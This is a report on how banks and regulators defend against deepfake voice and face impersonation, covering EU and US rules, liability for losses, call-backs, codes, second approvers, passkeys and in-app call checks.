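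The new text is less strict about biometrics. The background to the EBA's *Independence of the elements for SCA* explains that in 2018 the EBA took the position that the two elements must come from different categories. Article 85(12) of the agreed text, set out in the Council of the EU's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026), lets a bank take both elements from the inherence category, which covers biometrics, if it shows its national authority that the two are always independent and that security stays high.

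A face and a voice could therefore, in principle, be enough for a payment without a registered phone or password. The EBA has 18 months from the law's entry into force to write guidelines on judging independence, which leaves banks about three months before the rules apply. The EBA could rule out this pair by refusing to treat two traits as independent when the same recording reveals both.

Article 85(7) exempts mail and telephone orders from strong customer authentication if the bank's checks allow "a form of authentication". A bank therefore appears free to accept a matching voice as its only check on a payment ordered by phone. Some other requests may still need two elements, because Article 85(1) also requires them for any remote action that might carry a risk of payment fraud.

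The regulation is stricter about linking a phone to an account, the step on which the security of face unlock depends. The bank must use strong customer authentication and more than one communication channel to activate a banking app. If the customer activates the app remotely, the bank must notify them immediately, and the app starts working only after four hours unless the customer has changed that delay. These rules do not apply when a new customer first signs up through an app, the stage at which the man in the ABN AMRO case used altered selfies.

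### Counting factors and resisting copies

Under a rule that counts factors, a PIN and a voice make two, because a PIN is something you know and a voice is something you are. A rule about copying is based on what an impostor would need. An impostor needs the customer's phone to use a fingerprint stored on it, but needs a short recording and free software to copy the customer's voice. A PIN and a voice may therefore give hardly any protection against a criminal who has bought the PIN and found a video of the customer, even though they still count as two factors.

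Banks and auditors can count authentication factors without debating how good voice cloning has become, and lawmakers do not have to revise the rule when the technology changes. Counting also does not favour one supplier's product over another's. But the EBA's list dates from 2019, and a voice still counts as much as it did then, even though copying one has become far cheaper.

NIST's ban also has drawbacks. It applies no matter how good a voice system's detector is, and callers without a smartphone lose an easy way to prove who they are. The ban still seems the safer default, because even Neural Defend's detector missed many clones played through a loudspeaker. An agency could presumably still use voice software to look for known fraudsters, since that is not a login.

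A proof of identity that is hard to copy can still be vulnerable to other tricks. An impostor can't copy a one-time code in advance but can persuade the customer to read it out, and NIST does not class such codes as phishing-resistant.

India's rule falls between the two. The Reserve Bank of India's September 2025 directions, in force since April 2026, require two distinct factors for digital payments. For most of these payments, at least one factor must be dynamic, meaning that the customer creates or proves it afresh for each transaction. A voice or a face doesn't change from one payment to the next, so a bank that accepts one as a factor also needs a dynamic factor, such as a one-time code or a key on the customer's phone.

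### What supervisors advise

In *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, a speech given in April 2025, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr urged banks to adopt "facial recognition, voice analysis, and behavioral biometrics to detect potential deepfakes". Barr was recommending voice analysis to catch fakes, while NIST's ban, published three months later, concerns voice as proof of identity. A bank could follow both by checking for signs of synthetic speech and not counting a voice match as proof of identity.

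Barr also warned that banks often use voice checks, "which may become vulnerable to Gen AI tools". The wording was cautious, since a cloned voice had been used to access a Lloyds account two years earlier. Barr added that customers with the largest digital presence are the easiest to imitate, are often the most valuable targets, and may be the least willing to accept extra checks. The speech expressed Barr's own views and imposed no requirements on banks.

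New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers licensed in the state, had gone further in October 2024. In an industry letter on AI and cybersecurity, it advised companies to consider avoiding authentication by text message, voice or video, and to use methods that deepfakes can't imitate, such as digital certificates and physical security keys. The letter added no new requirements. The department's binding cybersecurity regulation still bases its requirement on the number of authentication factors, and gives a biometric characteristic as an example of one. A New York bank that accepts a password and a voice may therefore comply with the regulation without following the advice.

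A month later FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, issued an alert about deepfakes, mainly fake identity documents that criminals use to open accounts. It recommended both phishing-resistant logins and live checks in which the customer responds by audio or video. FinCEN and New York's regulator were addressing different situations, which explains why their advice seems to conflict. A new customer has no existing login key for the bank to check, and FinCEN thought a live check might expose a fake, though it acknowledged that criminals might be able to generate convincing responses. Its warning signs include a customer using third-party webcam software during the check or asking to switch to another way of communicating because of supposed technical glitches.

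Asian supervisors mostly still accept facial checks but have asked for better tests. Hong Kong's Monetary Authority has allowed banks to open accounts remotely since 2019 if they authenticate the applicant's identity document and match the applicant to it, for example with facial recognition and liveness detection. A 2025 paper on deepfakes from the Monetary Authority of Singapore separates the risk of attacks on biometric checks from the risk of someone impersonating colleagues or executives. This distinction is useful because liveness software helps only with the first.

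India lets banks identify new customers on a live video call with a trained official. The Reserve Bank requires software that checks for a live face, and officials must vary their questions to show that the call is not a recording. Varied questions, like random prompts in a selfie check, are a much weaker defence against a live face swap than against a recording.

In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), a letter dated 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, told the heads of the largest euro-area banks to submit an action plan by 31 October. Buch described the threat of AI that finds and exploits software flaws very quickly, so the priorities were faster patching, better monitoring and closer control of technology suppliers. These requests differ from one supplier's description of them. The letter mentions multi-factor authentication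 once, in a list of basic controls, and never mentions voices, video or biometrics.

*What the European Central Bank's October 2026 AI cyber mandate means*, published by the security key maker Yubico, nevertheless presents the letter as a reason to give all users phishing-resistant logins and to stop help desks from trusting voices. Its advice about help desks is sound, but a bank could submit a plan that met every point in Buch's letter and still accept voiceprints.

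The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but fraudsters will not do this. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, calls the lack of rules on identity verification a "gaping hole".

### Who pays when an impostor succeeds

European law has no special rule for losses caused by cloned voices or faces. Who bears the loss depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. If a clone fools the bank, the customer has not authorised the payment, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day.

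The EU Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) describes a ruling on that duty. A customer of a Polish bank lost about €700 after entering login details on a fake copy of the bank's website. The bank refused a refund, arguing that the customer had been grossly negligent. On 15 October 2026 the court ruled that the bank had to refund the money first and could then try to recover it by proving gross negligence. The bank could have refused only if it had reasonably suspected the customer of fraud and reported that suspicion to the authorities.

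Two weeks later the Council of the EU adopted a text that would change this order. According to the Council, Article 56 of the new regulation would let a bank hold back the refund if it has objective reasons to suspect gross negligence. The bank would then have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. The customer would wait longer, but the bank would still have to prove gross negligence.

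If the impostor used a cloned voice, the bank would struggle to show that the customer had been grossly negligent. Customers have to take reasonable steps to protect their security credentials, but nobody can keep their voice secret, and an impostor could clone it from something as ordinary as a radio interview. A successful clone also looks like an ordinary login in the bank's records, but under Article 55, a record showing that the bank authenticated the payment is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it. A bank that relies on a voice match may therefore need other evidence, such as a recording of the call.

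Customers have less protection when an impostor tricks them into paying, because the law treats the payment as authorised. The new regulation makes one exception. A bank must refund the full amount if a fraudster poses as the consumer's own bank, using a phone number, email address or other channel that appears to be the bank's. The consumer must report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and loses the refund if the bank proves that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Phone companies must also take measures against faked caller numbers, but these measures do not confirm to a bank which device is calling.

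| Whom the impostor deceives | Example | Who bears the loss under the agreed EU text |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, by imitating a customer | A cloned voice in telephone banking | Normally the bank |
| A consumer, by posing as their bank | A call that shows the bank's number | Normally the bank, if the consumer reports it promptly |
| A consumer, by posing as someone else | A cloned voice of a relative | Normally the consumer |
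| An employee, by posing as the boss | A fake video meeting like the one at Arup | Normally the company |

Payers in the last two rows might get a refund under Article 83, which requires the payer's bank and the recipient's bank to monitor payments for fraud. If the payer's bank can't show that both did so, it must refund the payer. The article is not limited to consumers, so a company tricked by a fake chief executive might recover its money if either bank failed to monitor the payment, but not merely because the fake was convincing.

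Britain protects consumers more broadly. Since October 2024 its banks have had to reimburse most people who were tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The rule covers scams in which someone poses as a relative as well as those in which someone poses as a bank, but the only businesses it protects are very small ones. Singapore's narrower framework, in force since December 2024, covers certain phishing scams. The bank pays if it failed in specified duties, such as sending alerts. If the bank met those duties, the phone company may have to pay, and if it doesn't, the customer bears the loss. In India a bank that breaks the Reserve Bank's rules on authentication must compensate the customer in full.

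American law gives the weakest protection to payments ordered by voice. Federal rules cap a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers at $50 if the consumer reports a missing card or code within two business days of learning of it. But those rules generally exclude one-off transfers arranged by calling the bank. For wire transfers, state law lets the bank pass the loss to the customer if it acted in good faith and followed an agreed security procedure that was "commercially reasonable". A customer whose bank accepted a cloned voice could cite NIST's ban and New York's letter as evidence that voice alone was not a reasonable procedure, though neither binds most banks.

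## Call-backs, one-time codes and second approvers

A company that can't trust the voice on a call can use out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request over a different channel from the one it arrived on. This works only if the person asking doesn't control or choose the second channel. The fraudsters arranged the meeting that reassured Arup's employee, but if the employee had called the chief financial officer's number in the staff directory, they would have needed control of that phone too to keep up the deception.

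### Call-backs

In a call-back, the employee hangs up and calls the person on a number already on file. Even a perfect voice clone doesn't help the impostor, because the real person answers. The employee also doesn't have to decide whether the first call was fake, which few people can do reliably. In AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026), 6% of the companies surveyed reported a confirmed deepfake incident, and 40% didn't know whether they had had one.

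The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 corporate treasury staff in January and found that 94% of their organisations used call-backs, checking transfer requests by calling an authorised contact at the payee on a number from official records. Call-backs had the best score of the eight measures in the survey, with 63% rating them very effective. These ratings are opinions, and a treasurer could rate a check highly even if it had never caught a fraudster.

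A fraudster posing as a client emailed new bank details to one respondent's company, which accepted them after staff called the number in the same email. Luck prevented a loss twice. The company's system failed to store the new details properly, so the payment went to the real client. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire transfer, which came back because the fraudster's account couldn't accept one.

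The call-back number therefore has to come from a record that predates the request. A patient fraudster can get round this by asking to change the contact details weeks before asking for money. Under NIST's guidelines, changing the phone number that receives login codes requires the same checks as registering a new device. Companies could be as strict about changes to call-back numbers, for example by confirming every change on the old number.

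A fraudster who has had the number moved to another SIM card will receive the call-back and can answer in a cloned voice, leaving the employee more confident than before the call. For a large payment, it's worth also ringing a second number, such as a desk phone or the line of a colleague in the same office.

Companies have no number on file for new suppliers. Sumit Advani, a former treasurer quoted by AFP, described a company that received a deepfake payment request through the workplace chat service Slack and then required new suppliers to confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. The recording may help investigators, but the call is weak proof of identity because the company doesn't know what the supplier's staff look like. Calling a number from an independent source, such as one of the supplier's existing customers, would be better evidence.

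### Codes and app prompts

A bank or employer can also confirm a login automatically with a short-lived code and a device the person registered earlier. Temoshok and colleagues accept two versions for US government systems, and an impostor would need the person's phone for either. In one, the person types a code sent to the phone into the login page. In the other, the login page shows the code and the person types or scans it into an app on the phone.

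The code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. The system must disable the method after at most 100 failed attempts in a row, and requesting a new code doesn't reset the count. With six-digit codes, someone who used all 100 guesses would have about one chance in 10,000 of getting in, which is also the highest chance a face check may have of accepting a stranger on a single attempt.

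NIST no longer accepts a third version, in which the user only has to compare two codes and tap to approve a prompt on the phone. People tended to approve without comparing, and attackers exploited this by sending repeated prompts until the user approved one to make them stop. Carrying the code from one device to the other shows that the user is taking part in the login. Picking the code from a short list isn't enough, since a random tap on a list of three would be right a third of the time.

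Email is barred because an account may need only a password, so an impostor who has stolen it can read the code. Someone could also intercept the message, or reroute it by tampering with the system that directs internet traffic. But the ban doesn't cover account-recovery codes, and recovery is the step that help-desk impostors exploit.

NIST still allows codes sent by text message or phone call because some public services need them, but they are the only method it classes as "restricted". An agency that uses them has to assess and accept the risk, warn users about it, offer at least one unrestricted alternative, and plan for the possibility that NIST will stop accepting them. Before sending a code, the agency should check for signs of a hijacked number, such as a recent SIM change or a move to another phone company.

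NIST counts none of these methods as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties a typed code to the login it was meant for. An impostor who gets the user to enter a code on a fake website can use it on the real site. A cryptographic key that signs a login for one named site doesn't have this weakness.

UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, says in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that criminals commonly talk customers into revealing codes, then use them to make a purchase or add the victim's card to a digital wallet. Between 2016 and 2025, cases of criminals using stolen card details online, by phone or by post rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits codes and similar checks with reducing the average, but total losses fell only slightly, from £432.3 million to £423.5 million. Codes seem to have made the average theft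 smaller without making card fraud rarer, although online shopping grew so much over the decade that total losses might have risen without codes.

A prompt gives more protection if it names the payee and the amount, because a customer who thinks they are cancelling a payment can see that they are about to make one. The customer still has to read the prompt while a persuasive caller is talking.

### Agreed phrases and private questions

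Two people who agree on a phrase in person don't need a second phone line later, because they have already used a separate channel. An impostor then has to know the phrase, which isn't in any recording of either person's voice. Only 42% of the organisations in AFP's survey used such passcodes for wire transfers, and 52% of those that did rated them very effective.

A phrase is a password that people say aloud, so it is easy to give away. An employee who opens a call with the phrase to prove their identity has told it to whoever is listening. The person who receives a request should therefore ask for the phrase and never offer it. An intruder reading the company's messages will also find any phrase sent by email or chat. If 20 people share a phrase, it proves only that the caller is one of them or has spoken to one of them.

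Private questions, such as the one about a book that exposed an impostor posing as Ferrari's chief executive, are harder to steal because nobody chooses them in advance. But the real boss may have forgotten the answer, and the employee must then be willing to refuse a genuine request. A company can make refusing easier by telling staff to call back whenever an answer is wrong.

### Second approvers

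If two people must approve a payment, a fraudster has to deceive both, or control the second person's login. In AFP's survey, 94% of organisations required a senior manager to approve payments above a threshold, and 52% rated this very effective.

The protection depends on the second person making a separate judgement. Suppose a fraudster can deceive one employee in five. If the two approvers judge independently, the fraudster deceives both only one time in 25. But if the second approver copies the first decision four times out of five, the chance that both approve is

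$$0.2\times(0.8+0.2\times0.2)=0.168$$

or about one in six, hardly better than having one approver. These figures are invented, but copying is an easy habit to fall into when the first approver is senior or the second has 40 payments to release before lunch.

Careful approvers can also check the wrong thing. Another respondent to AFP's survey described a scammer who took over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which passed every normal approval step. The invoices probably looked right because they came from the supplier's real address. The scammer also got the supplier's bank details changed before the treasury department could confirm them. A second approver helps most by making a different check from the first, such as phoning the supplier instead of rereading the invoice.

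Some British banks offer customers a similar second check on payments. Monzo lets them nominate a friend or relative who must approve large transfers, according to *New Nationwide call checker tool* by the consumer organisation Which?. Nationwide's staff will talk through a payment that a customer is unsure about, which Nationwide (2026) estimates prevents £300,000 of losses a month. It also promises to refund customers, subject to its terms, if they are scammed after staff tell them to go ahead, which gives it a good reason to advise them carefully. But the service only helps customers who already have doubts.

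### An urgent request for €2 million

Suppose an employee joins a video call in which the chief financial officer asks for €2 million to be sent abroad by that evening for a confidential purchase. The company has a written procedure with six steps. The delays below are rough guesses.

| Step | Delay | If the officer on the call is a fake | If the officer is real but has been deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
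| 1. End the call and enter the request in the payment system | 5 minutes | Continues | Continues |
| 2. Ring the officer on the directory number | 15 minutes | Stops here | Fails, because the officer confirms |
| 3. Ring whoever first asked the officer for the money, on a number found independently | 2 hours | Not needed | Stops here |
| 4. Ring the payee on a number from official records | 1 hour | Not needed | Stops it only if the payee is a real company that knows nothing of the deal |
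| 5. A second approver repeats step 3 | 1 hour | Not needed | Catches a mistake in step 3, unless the approver only reads the notes |
| 6. Release the money the next morning | Overnight | Not needed | Gives everyone time to have doubts |

The call-back in step 2 stops the deepfake after about 20 minutes. It fails if the real officer was deceived into making the request, as Fideuram's chairman was. An agreed phrase would fail too, because the officer knows it. Step 3 deals with this case by checking with whoever started the chain, without using any contact details from the request.

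Secrecy is the main obstacle to step 3, because a fraudster will have told the officer not to discuss the deal. The procedure can address this by naming someone, such as the head of internal audit, who is always allowed to know about a confidential payment and can make the call.

The full procedure takes more than four hours plus a night. At an interest rate of 3% a year, holding €2 million for one day costs about €164. If staff time brings the total to €400, the procedure pays for itself when it stops one fraud in every 5,000 such requests. Delaying a deal with a real deadline could cost much more, but if a company waives the procedure for urgent payments, fraudsters can avoid it by claiming urgency. AFP recommends publishing standard turnaround times for payments and examining emergency requests with extra care. Staff can also say no to a superior more easily when they can point to a standard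 time.

### Customers checking that it is really the bank

When a bank rings a customer, the customer has to work out whether the caller is genuine, usually from an unfamiliar voice and a phone number that fraudsters can fake. The caller may then ask for security details to confirm the customer's identity. Even customers who know that fraudsters pose as banks can be unsure what to do. In Nationwide's research, 28% of people weren't confident they could recognise a genuine call from their bank.

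Customers can also call back. In Britain they can hang up and dial 159, where an automated menu connects them to their bank, and staff say whether the call was genuine. This is safer than ringing a number the caller supplied. According to Which?, participating banks include HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

Some banking apps now show whether the customer is on a call with the bank. The app gets this information from the bank's own systems, so an impostor would have to control those systems or the app to change the message. Monzo introduced this in 2023, and Nationwide followed in January 2026 with a screen that shows either the name of the member of staff on the call or a message that the customer isn't on a call with Nationwide. At AMP, an Australian bank, a green banner appears in the app during a genuine call. Barclays customers can instead ask the caller to send a notification to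 their app.

Where the message appears matters. Monzo puts it in the security settings, where only a customer who already has doubts will look. According to Finextra's *Starling Bank bids to curtail bank impersonation scams*, Starling, another app-based bank, shows it when a customer opens the app to make a payment. It therefore also reaches customers who suspect nothing. Revolut's app detects when the customer is on a call and shows whether the other person is a Revolut agent. These tools offer little protection if the caller claims to be from the police or a different bank, or has prepared the customer to ignore the message.

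In *Making it clear when we’re on a call with you* (2023), Monzo wrote only that it hoped the feature would stop impersonation scams. It has since told Which? that customers have used the feature to identify and report more than 18,000 attempted frauds. That is a substantial number, but it counts attempts rather than money saved, and some of those customers would have hung up anyway.

### What has happened to losses

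Reported losses to impersonation fraud have been falling in Britain. UK Finance recorded £55.5 million lost in 2025 to people posing as a bank or the police, the least since 2020. Losses to fake chief executives fell to £5.6 million, the least since 2021. UK Finance suggests that on-screen warnings, and a service that checks whether the payee's name matches the account, may help to catch such payments. Its figures don't isolate the effect of call-backs or call-status messages, and they leave out any fraud that companies didn't report.

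Total losses from payments that customers were tricked into making still rose by 19%, to £576.4 million. The growth came from scams such as fake investments, false romances and goods that never arrive. In these scams the customer pays the person they meant to pay, so confirming who is asking for the money can't prevent the loss. Some criminals may have moved to these scams because impersonation had become harder, but the figures can't show whether this happened.

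According to the same report, losses from criminals getting into accounts through telephone banking fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance calls voice biometrics an effective defence, but acknowledges that fewer people now bank by phone. If criminals were already using cloned voices to empty many British accounts, these losses should have risen.

The rule that has made British banks refund most scam victims since October 2024 provides better evidence that banks' controls reduce fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, found that banks tightened their controls partly because of the rule. In the rule's first year, the value of scam payments was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than the 2023 average. It fell most at the firms that had had the highest fraud rates, as one would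 expect if the rule was working. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, handling claims and administration, so the estimated net saving was £17 million to £29 million a year.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group and couldn't rule out other causes. Its data also missed scams that victims had not yet noticed or reported, which may exaggerate the fall. UK Finance objected that its own figures had risen by 19%. The two counts differ mainly because Frontier dates a scam by when the payment happened, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the case. Many investment scams that banks closed in 2025 probably began before the rule. Frontier's method is better for judging the rule, but its estimate covers all the controls together, so it can't show whether a call-back saved more than a warning.

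Another of these controls is delaying suspicious payments. In *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, the British government proposed letting banks hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The FCA, which regulates British financial firms, later issued guidance on when they may do so. The extra time could be valuable, because several victims in the published cases discovered the fraud soon after paying. The finance employee in Shaanxi rang her boss after sending the money, and if the bank had held the payment, she could have cancelled it after that call.

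A bank that adds a call-status message to its payment screen could test whether it reduces fraud losses. For the first six months, the bank could show the message to a randomly chosen half of its customers, then compare how much each half lost to people posing as the bank.

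## Passkeys and signed credentials

A call-status message helps a customer recognise the bank but doesn't verify the customer. Some banks now do that with a cryptographic key on the customer's phone instead of a voice or a set of questions. The best-known kind is the passkey, which signs a login request for one named site or app. A fraudster can't copy a passkey from a voicemail greeting, and a customer can't read one out to a caller.

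### How a passkey login works

To create a passkey, the user's device generates a pair of numbers. It keeps one, the private key, and gives the other, the public key, to the site. The device signs with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. Working out the private key from the public one would take far too long on any existing computer.

RSA, an older signature method, shows how this is possible. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the device raises it to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The site raises the result to the power 3 and again keeps the remainder:

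$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16 \qquad\qquad 16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$$

The site gets its 4 back, so it accepts 16 as a genuine signature without seeing the 7. This toy key is easy to break, because anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate the 7. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and most passkeys use a newer method that gets similar protection from shorter numbers.

A login with a passkey has five steps.

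1. When the user registers, the phone creates a new key pair for that site and sends the site the public key.
2. When the user returns, the site sends a challenge, a random number that it has not used before. NIST requires at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion values.
3. The browser tells the phone the address of the site that sent the challenge, and the phone looks for a key registered under that name.
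4. The user unlocks the key with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN.
5. The phone signs the challenge together with the site's name, and the site checks the signature.

In slightly simplified form, the signature is

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(H(\text{site name})\,\Vert\,\text{flags}\,\Vert\,H(\text{challenge},\text{web address})\big)$$

where *k* is the private key, *H* condenses any text into a short code, and ‖ joins the pieces together. The flags record, among other things, whether the user unlocked the key. Because the challenge changes every time, a recording of yesterday's login is useless today, whereas a recording of "my voice is my password" keeps its value for years.

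An impostor can get past passwords and texted codes by copying a bank's site at a slightly different address and passing everything the customer enters to the real bank. This fails with a passkey because the browser reports the copy's address and the phone finds no key for it, so the impostor receives nothing to pass on. Even if the phone did sign, the signature would cover the wrong address and the bank would reject it.

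### What makes a login phishing-resistant

NIST calls a login method phishing-resistant if it keeps secrets and valid login proofs from anyone impersonating the site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. That last condition rules out one-time codes and approval prompts. A passkey meets it, so it protects even customers who believe the fake site is real.

NIST recognises two ways of achieving this. Passkeys use verifier name binding, which ties the signature to the name of the site. The weak point is the system of digital certificates that sites use to prove they own their names. If an impostor obtained a false certificate for the bank's real address and also diverted the customer's traffic, the name would match.

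Channel binding closes this gap by making the device sign an identifier of the encrypted connection. An impostor in the middle has one connection to the customer and another to the bank, with different identifiers, so the bank can tell that the signature was made for a different connection. NIST considers channel binding more secure but accepts both. For most banks the difference is small, since obtaining a false certificate is far harder than cloning a voice.

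A much easier attack is to avoid the passkey. A fake site can claim that the passkey isn't working and ask for a password and a code, and the customer will comply if the real site sometimes does the same. Companies get the full benefit of passkeys only when they remove the weaker methods. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* that this is rare, though LY Corporation plans to make passkeys compulsory for Yahoo Japan users in spring 2027. Criminals can also wait until the user has logged in. Malicious software on the user's computer may then copy the token that keeps the user logged in, which criminals can use without the passkey.

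### Where the face and the fingerprint go

When a user unlocks a passkey with their face, the phone makes the comparison and the site receives only confirmation that the unlock succeeded. A remote impostor therefore cannot submit a deepfake of the customer. The face check protects the key against people who have picked up the phone, a much smaller group than everyone with an internet connection.

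A thief who has the phone can try the PIN instead. NIST allows PINs as short as four digits but requires the device to stop accepting guesses after at most ten wrong attempts. If the owner chose a four-digit PIN at random, ten guesses give the thief one chance in 1,000. The chance is higher if the owner chose a birthday.

Some passkeys never leave the device that created them, which may be a phone or a security key (a small piece of hardware that plugs into a computer). Others synchronise through a cloud account, so the user still has them after losing a phone. But an impostor who takes over the cloud account may get the passkeys too, so the security of a bank that accepts them depends partly on the cloud provider's recovery procedure. NIST accepts synchronised passkeys for most purposes but not at its highest level of assurance. According to the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026*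 (2026), half of the organisations using passkeys for their staff use both kinds.

### Signing during a phone call

A bank can get a digital signature from a caller through an app during the call. The caller gives a name or account number, and the agent's software sends a challenge to the app registered to that customer. When the customer unlocks the app and approves, the app signs the challenge and the agent's screen shows that the check succeeded, so the agent doesn't have to judge the voice. Auth0, which sells login software, describes this arrangement for bank call centres. SELCO's *Push Authentication* explains that a digital signature from the member's registered device backs each approval at the American credit union, so moving the member's phone number to another SIM card doesn't help an impostor.

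Australia's CommBank checks customers this way on both incoming and outgoing calls. CommBank's *What is CallerCheck?* describes the app message as the bank's preferred method of identification. If a customer gets a message without having been on a call, they can answer "No", and the bank then locks access to the account as a precaution. The bank also uses the app to identify customers in branches, so they don't have to recite personal details in front of a queue (CommBank's *What is CustomerCheck?*). Its subsidiary Bankwest has introduced the same tool for calls (Bankwest's *Verify calls securely with CallerCheck*).

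These approvals have a weakness that passkey logins don't. Suppose a criminal rings a customer, claiming to be from the bank, and at the same time rings the bank, claiming to be the customer. The bank sends its message to the customer's app. The customer approves it because the criminal has just said to expect a security check, and the bank then believes the criminal is the customer.

The signature in this attack is genuine, but nothing links it to the phone line the criminal is using. The main defence is the wording of the message. CommBank's customers confirm a call they made with "Yes, I did" and a call they received with "Yes, I want to continue", so an attentive customer could notice that the question doesn't match the call.

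A bank can remove this gap by carrying the call inside its app. In November 2025 the Singaporean bank OCBC (2025) began letting retail customers call its contact centre from its app after logging in. The call reaches the agent through the connection the customer has already authenticated, so a criminal on an ordinary phone line can't use the customer's approval. This works much like channel binding, but for a conversation instead of a web page.

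OCBC still asks security questions on these calls when a customer requests a high-risk transaction. These questions are one of the weakest proofs of identity, and a second signature covering the transaction itself would be much stronger.

The first OCBC customers to use voiceprints, in September 2015, no longer needed PINs, one-time passwords or security questions on the phone, according to Finextra's *DBS to roll out voice authentication*. In its 2025 announcement, OCBC says it wants to rely less on security questions and text-message codes. The announcement doesn't mention voiceprints, so it is unclear whether OCBC still uses them.

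Other banks have built similar services. Ulster Bank's *In-app secure call* describes a notification that asks the customer to log in, confirm their identity and start the call from the app. The bank promises never to send this request during a call, so a customer who receives one while talking to someone claiming to be from the bank has good reason to hang up. Ulster Bank still recognises its business customers by voice. iTnews' *NAB deploys in-app calling* reported that one of the main aims of National Australia Bank's version was to identify customers before they reached any of its 4,500 agents. Westpac, also Australian, is gradually introducing SafeCall, which delivers its calls to customers through the app.

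The American lender Exchange Bank verifies customers during calls without an app. The agent sends the customer a link that opens a biometric or passkey check (Exchange Bank's *New Secure Verification Process*). The link expires quickly, and a passkey would not work on a fake page. But customers learn from the service that a bank employee may ask them to tap a link during a call, and criminals can send links too.

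Criminals have already imitated the app-based checks. In July 2026 ANZ (2026) warned its customers in New Zealand about callers who posed as the bank by sending fake "security verification" messages by text, email and WhatsApp. The real Caller Check appears only in ANZ's app, and the criminals had not broken it. They relied on customers who had heard of the check but did not know where it appears.

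| Service | What the customer does | What a success proves | Who can't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommBank CallerCheck | Approves a message in the app during a call | Someone with the registered app approved a call | Customers without the app, who get the standard check |
| DBS's *Customer Call Verification* | Approves the bank's call with the app's digital token | Someone with the registered token approved the call | Customers with a physical token |
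| Exchange Bank link | Opens a link and uses biometrics or a passkey | Someone passed the check set up at enrolment | Customers without a smartphone, who get another method |
| OCBC in-app call | Logs in and rings from the app | The voice comes from the logged-in app | Customers without the app |
| Westpac SafeCall | Answers the bank's call in the app | The call comes from the bank | Customers without the app |

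Xapo Bank uses spoken codes instead. The bank says that when it calls a customer, its app shows one code for the employee to read out and another for the customer to read back. This lets each side check the other, but it also gets customers used to reading codes aloud to callers, a habit fraudsters depend on. Android phones can protect customers even if they don't check the caller's identity. If a participating bank identifies a call in its name as fake, the phone ends the call automatically, according to Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*.

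### Wallets, staff credentials and meetings

A key on a phone shows that the same phone is being used again. It doesn't show the owner's legal name, and it is no use to an organisation that has never dealt with the owner before. A digital identity wallet, an app that holds signed statements about its owner, such as a driving licence, can help with both problems.

An authority checks the owner's identity once, then signs a statement that contains the owner's name, date of birth and the phone's public key. When a bank asks for proof, the phone's wallet sends this statement and signs a fresh challenge. The bank checks the authority's signature to confirm that it vouched for these details, and the phone's signature to confirm that the device holding the matching key is responding now.

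NIST treats a proof of identity from a digital wallet as phishing-resistant if the wallet signs it and names the intended recipient, because a fake site then can't pass it on to the real one. Under the same rules, a wallet hosted on a company's server does not qualify as a login key, because an impostor could log in to it over the internet just as its owner does.

The EU's 2024 digital identity law requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026 and banks to accept it about a year later. The FIDO Alliance is developing a programme to certify wallets. Singapore already has a national digital identity, Singpass, which DBS uses when a customer first sets up the token in its app.

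Employers can also issue signed credentials. American federal civilian staff carry personal identity verification (PIV) cards, and military staff carry common access cards. A chip in the card holds a key, and the card signs details of the encrypted connection, which NIST uses as its example of channel binding. A successful login proves that the employee's government-issued card is in use at the other end of the connection. Microsoft's Entra Verified ID, available since 2022, lets a company place a signed staff credential on an employee's phone, and a help desk can ask for it during a call. Presenting it proves that the employer issued the credential to the holder of that phone. An optional check compares a live selfie with the photograph in the credential, but this brings back some of the weaknesses of remote face checks.

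Credentials also have to expire. If a company doesn't cancel a former employee's credential, that person can still use it to pass as a current employee.

Meeting software can show a name that comes from a login instead of one that the participant typed. In 2022 Zoom added this for encrypted meetings of companies that use Okta for logins, with a mark beside each participant whom Okta has verified. The mark proves that someone logged in to that person's company account, but not that the face in the picture is theirs, so its value depends on how hard the login is to steal.

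The fake colleagues in the Arup meeting could not have earned a mark, because the fraudsters had not got into the company's systems. But the fraudsters arranged the meeting and could have chosen software that shows no marks, so the employee would have had to notice that the marks were missing. A company can make this easier with a rule that nobody acts on a payment request from a meeting unless the meeting took place on the company's own account.

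### How many people and companies use keys

The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated in May that 5 billion passkeys were in use. The figure the previous October was about 3 billion, according to Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025). The alliance exists to promote passkeys, and its members include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The estimate also counts passkeys rather than people, so someone with passkeys for a bank, a shop and two email accounts adds four to the total.

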